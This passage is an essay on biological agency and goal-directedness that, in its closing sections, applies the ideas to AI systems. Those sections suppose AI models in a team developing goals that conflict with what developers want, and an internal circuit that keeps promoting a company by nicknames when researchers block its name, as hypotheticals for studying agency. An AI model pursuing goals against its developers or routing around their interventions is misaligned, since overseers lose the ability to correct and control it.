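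The numbers sorted themselves without a controller. When some were faulty and wouldn't move, the lists ended up in better order than those that an ordinary program sorted under the same conditions. The researchers also reported two surprises:

- A list sometimes became less orderly before it became more so. They compared this to *delayed gratification*, in which an animal gives up something now for more later.
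- When numbers following different rules shared a list, those with the same rule tended to gather together for a while, although no rule mentioned this.

The first surprise depends partly on how one measures order. In the list 3, 4, 1, 2, two neighbouring pairs are in the right order, 3–4 and 1–2. Swapping the 4 and the 1 gives 3, 1, 4, 2, which has only one such pair, so by this measure the list seems to have taken a step back. But if we count all the pairs in the wrong order, including numbers that aren't neighbours, the swap reduces the total from four to three. Every swap of two neighbours that are in the wrong order reduces this total by exactly one, so by this measure the list only goes downhill, like the marble in the bowl. In some versions the setbacks grew as more numbers were faulty, which is a reason to think they were more than noise. Even so, they disappear when we count differently,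 so they are weak evidence that the list is giving anything up.

The gathering wasn't in the instructions and is probably a side effect of the rules moving numbers in different ways, so it is more like the heart's thumping sound than a goal. It fades as the list nears its final order, and nothing in the rules would restore it if someone broke it up.

### Walsh's organisms and their opportunities

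The philosopher Denis Walsh starts from the whole organism. As Nahas and Sachs explain, his account relies on three ideas that define one another. An organism has *goals*, a *repertoire* of things it can do, and surroundings that offer *affordances*, which are opportunities or obstacles in reaching those goals. A fallen log is an obstacle to a fleeing deer but an opportunity for a beetle looking for a place to lay eggs. For Walsh, an agent is a system that adjusts what it does according to its affordances.

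Walsh doesn't try to say what kind of inner organisation makes this possible. The philosopher Fermín Fulda, who shares his approach, compares agency to the viscosity of a liquid, which is real and explains how the liquid flows, even though we don't define it in terms of molecules. Walsh thinks we can explain *how* an organism does something by its mechanisms and *why* by its goals, and that each explanation is complete without the other.

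Walsh also thinks that this should change how biologists explain evolution. The usual account is that mutations supply new variants and selection sorts them. Walsh argues that organisms, by coping with new conditions, also affect which changes turn out to be useful. In a 2014 experiment that illustrates the idea, Emily Standen and colleagues raised bichirs, fish that can breathe air, on land for eight months. These fish held their heads higher than bichirs raised in water, and their fins slipped less as they walked. The bones supporting their fins also grew differently, in ways that resemble changes in fossils from when vertebrates moved onto land.

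The experiment shows how an organism's response could come before genetic change. The fish's genes stayed the same, so inherited differences would still have to spread through selection for later generations to walk better from birth.

Some supporters go further and deny that natural selection causes anything. According to *Evolutionary Causation and Teleosemantics* (2023), selection is a statistical summary of many individual lives, and the activities of organisms cause adaptation. Although selected-effect theories seem to need selection to be a cause, they could probably still hold if this is right, because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping, and that is part of why hearts exist now.

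### Whether agency helps biologists

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, argue that this approach has produced no research program. They recognise two kinds of goal-directedness. One is adaptation, which natural selection explains. The other depends on mental representation and is found only in some animals. They see nothing else common to yeast, ferns and mammals that a further notion of agency could explain.

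Critics' best argument against attributing goals to cells is that a goal explains nothing unless we can identify it by something other than the outcome. If a stem cell becomes a muscle cell, somement might say that this was its goal, but by the same reasoning, a stem cell that died would have had death as its goal. Critics also reject the argument that because minds evolved gradually, simple organisms must have minds to some small degree. Flight in birds evolved gradually too, but it doesn't help to say that their wingless ancestors could fly slightly.

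The science writer Philip Ball objects in *A response to ‘Biological agency’* that the paper he is answering chose a very broad target. That paper attributes to its opponents the view that neither mechanisms nor selection can explain agency, and Ball agrees that such a bold claim would need strong proof. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) want to judge the approach by whether it is testable and leads researchers to new discoveries.

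By that standard the flatworms are the best case. Selection presumably never favoured two-headed worms, so we would expect one head from the worms' evolutionary history. To predict what a particular worm will regrow, we need to know its present electrical state, which we can measure before it regrows anything. That measurement meets the demand for evidence other than the outcome. The idea that a worm stores a pattern also gave the team a reason to cut the normal-looking worms again, but an engineer could use that idea without calling the worm an agent. DiFrisco and Gawne could accept the whole experiment as a discovery about an evolved feedback mechanism that had gone wrong.

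Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, take a middle position on explanations in terms of goals, which they think can be shorter and can suggest hypotheses but may leave out important details. They offer a rough test for which things are candidates for having goals. A thing is a candidate if it can be moved elsewhere within its normal surroundings and still maintain itself and reproduce, without somebody fitting it back into a particular place. Most organisms pass, as do many single cells and even beehives, which beekeepers routinely move. Genes, tissues and organs mostly fail. For example, a transplanted kidney soon dies unless a surgeon connects it to a blood supply.

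By this test, if anything has the goal of moving the jaw to its proper place, it is the tadpole and not the jaw.

These cases also seem to strengthen Okasha's doubt that goal-directed processes form one kind, because their mechanisms differ. A bacterium compares conditions at two moments, a flatworm's regrowth depends on voltages across its body, and a tadpole's face depends on remodelling cartilage and muscle. Levin can fairly answer that a clock is still a clock whether it uses a pendulum or a quartz crystal. But then the cases have only their behaviour in common, and judging by behaviour also made the marble count as goal-directed.

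Behaviour can also make a system look cleverer than it is. Okasha attributes the *Portia* spider's detours to a simple rule about horizontal lines and adds that explaining them by the spider's beliefs and desires would hinder understanding. But in 2016 Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson put *Portia* and related spiders on a tower from which they could see two boxes, only one of which held prey. To reach the prey, the spiders had to climb down, lose sight of it and choose between two roundabout walkways, sometimes passing the wrong one first. All 15 species chose the right walkway more often than the wrong one. A rule about the lines a spider can currently see doesn't easily explain this, and Cross and Jackson concluded that the spiders represent the route or the prey. The simple explanation can therefore be wrong too, and in both cases it took an experiment to find out.

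### Machines without minds

If a tadpole's face can develop towards a goal, having a goal doesn't require thoughts or feelings. The argument that language models cannot have goals because they have no minds would then fail. To show that a particular model has a goal, researchers would still have to disturb it and see whether it recovers, as they did with the tadpoles, or find an inner state that redirects it, as they did with the flatworms.

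But a thermostat also recovers from disturbances. Levin accepts this and places thermostats low on his scale. López-Díaz and Gershenson object that if we find agency wherever an observer can identify a preferred state, we can no longer tell standards a system produces for itself from those a user has given it.

A proposal for regulating AI faces a similar difficulty. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring a system's agency by how rigid its preferences are, how well it operates without supervision, and how persistently it pursues its goals, without assuming anything about minds. A thermostat does well on the first two measures because it never changes its preferred temperature and can run unattended for years. It does poorly on the third because they expect a persistent system to change its strategy when the first one fails, and a thermostat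 in a room with an open window can only keep heating. A coding model that reads an error message and tries something else does much better on this measure. Persistence therefore seems the most useful measure for separating the two systems, although they differ only by degree and there is no clear line between them.

In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) argue that when machines seem to be agents, the agency really belongs to the people who made them. The flatworms make this harder to accept as a general rule, because where a goal came from doesn't determine what has it now. Experimenters caused the worms to grow two heads, but months later, in plain water, the worms themselves kept regrowing them.

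### Goals of a network's parts

Levin's account of cancer suggests that part of a system can pursue a goal that harms the whole, much as sperm-killing genes spread at a fly's expense. The same could happen in a team of AI models if developers reward one for finishing code quickly and another for finding faults in it. Each may then have a goal that conflicts with the other's and with what the developers want from the team.

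Agency is harder to establish for the parts of a single network. A part can correct its course only if it can detect the effects of what it has done. While a typical language model is producing one token, signals pass through its layers in one direction, so a part gets no feedback. The token then becomes part of the next input, which gives the part a chance to respond. For example, a circuit might push the model to mention a certain company. If researchers prevent the model from writing the company's name, and the circuit then promotes a nickname or a description of the company's products, the circuit has some plasticity.

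The researchers would still need to show that the flexibility belongs to the circuit and not to the rest of the network. Following Bourrat and Barron's idea, they could move the circuit by copying its weights into a related model that doesn't tend to bring up the company. If the second model began to bring up the company in whatever ways were available, the goal could plausibly be attributed to the circuit. Most circuits would probably stop working, as a transplanted kidney would if it weren't connected to the body.

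Watson (2023) offers a test for whether an ability belongs to the whole rather than to its parts. The system must be able to give up short-term gains for larger later ones, and the knowledge that lets it do so can lie in relations among its parts that experience has changed. A trained network that takes a long detour to reach its goal fits this description well, because training spreads what it has learned over many weights.

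A network may also pursue conflicting goals without having a separate part for each. When a language model writes both sides of a negotiation over a car, the buyer tries to lower the price and the seller tries to raise it. The same weights produce both characters, so no edit to the network is guaranteed to remove one and leave the other.
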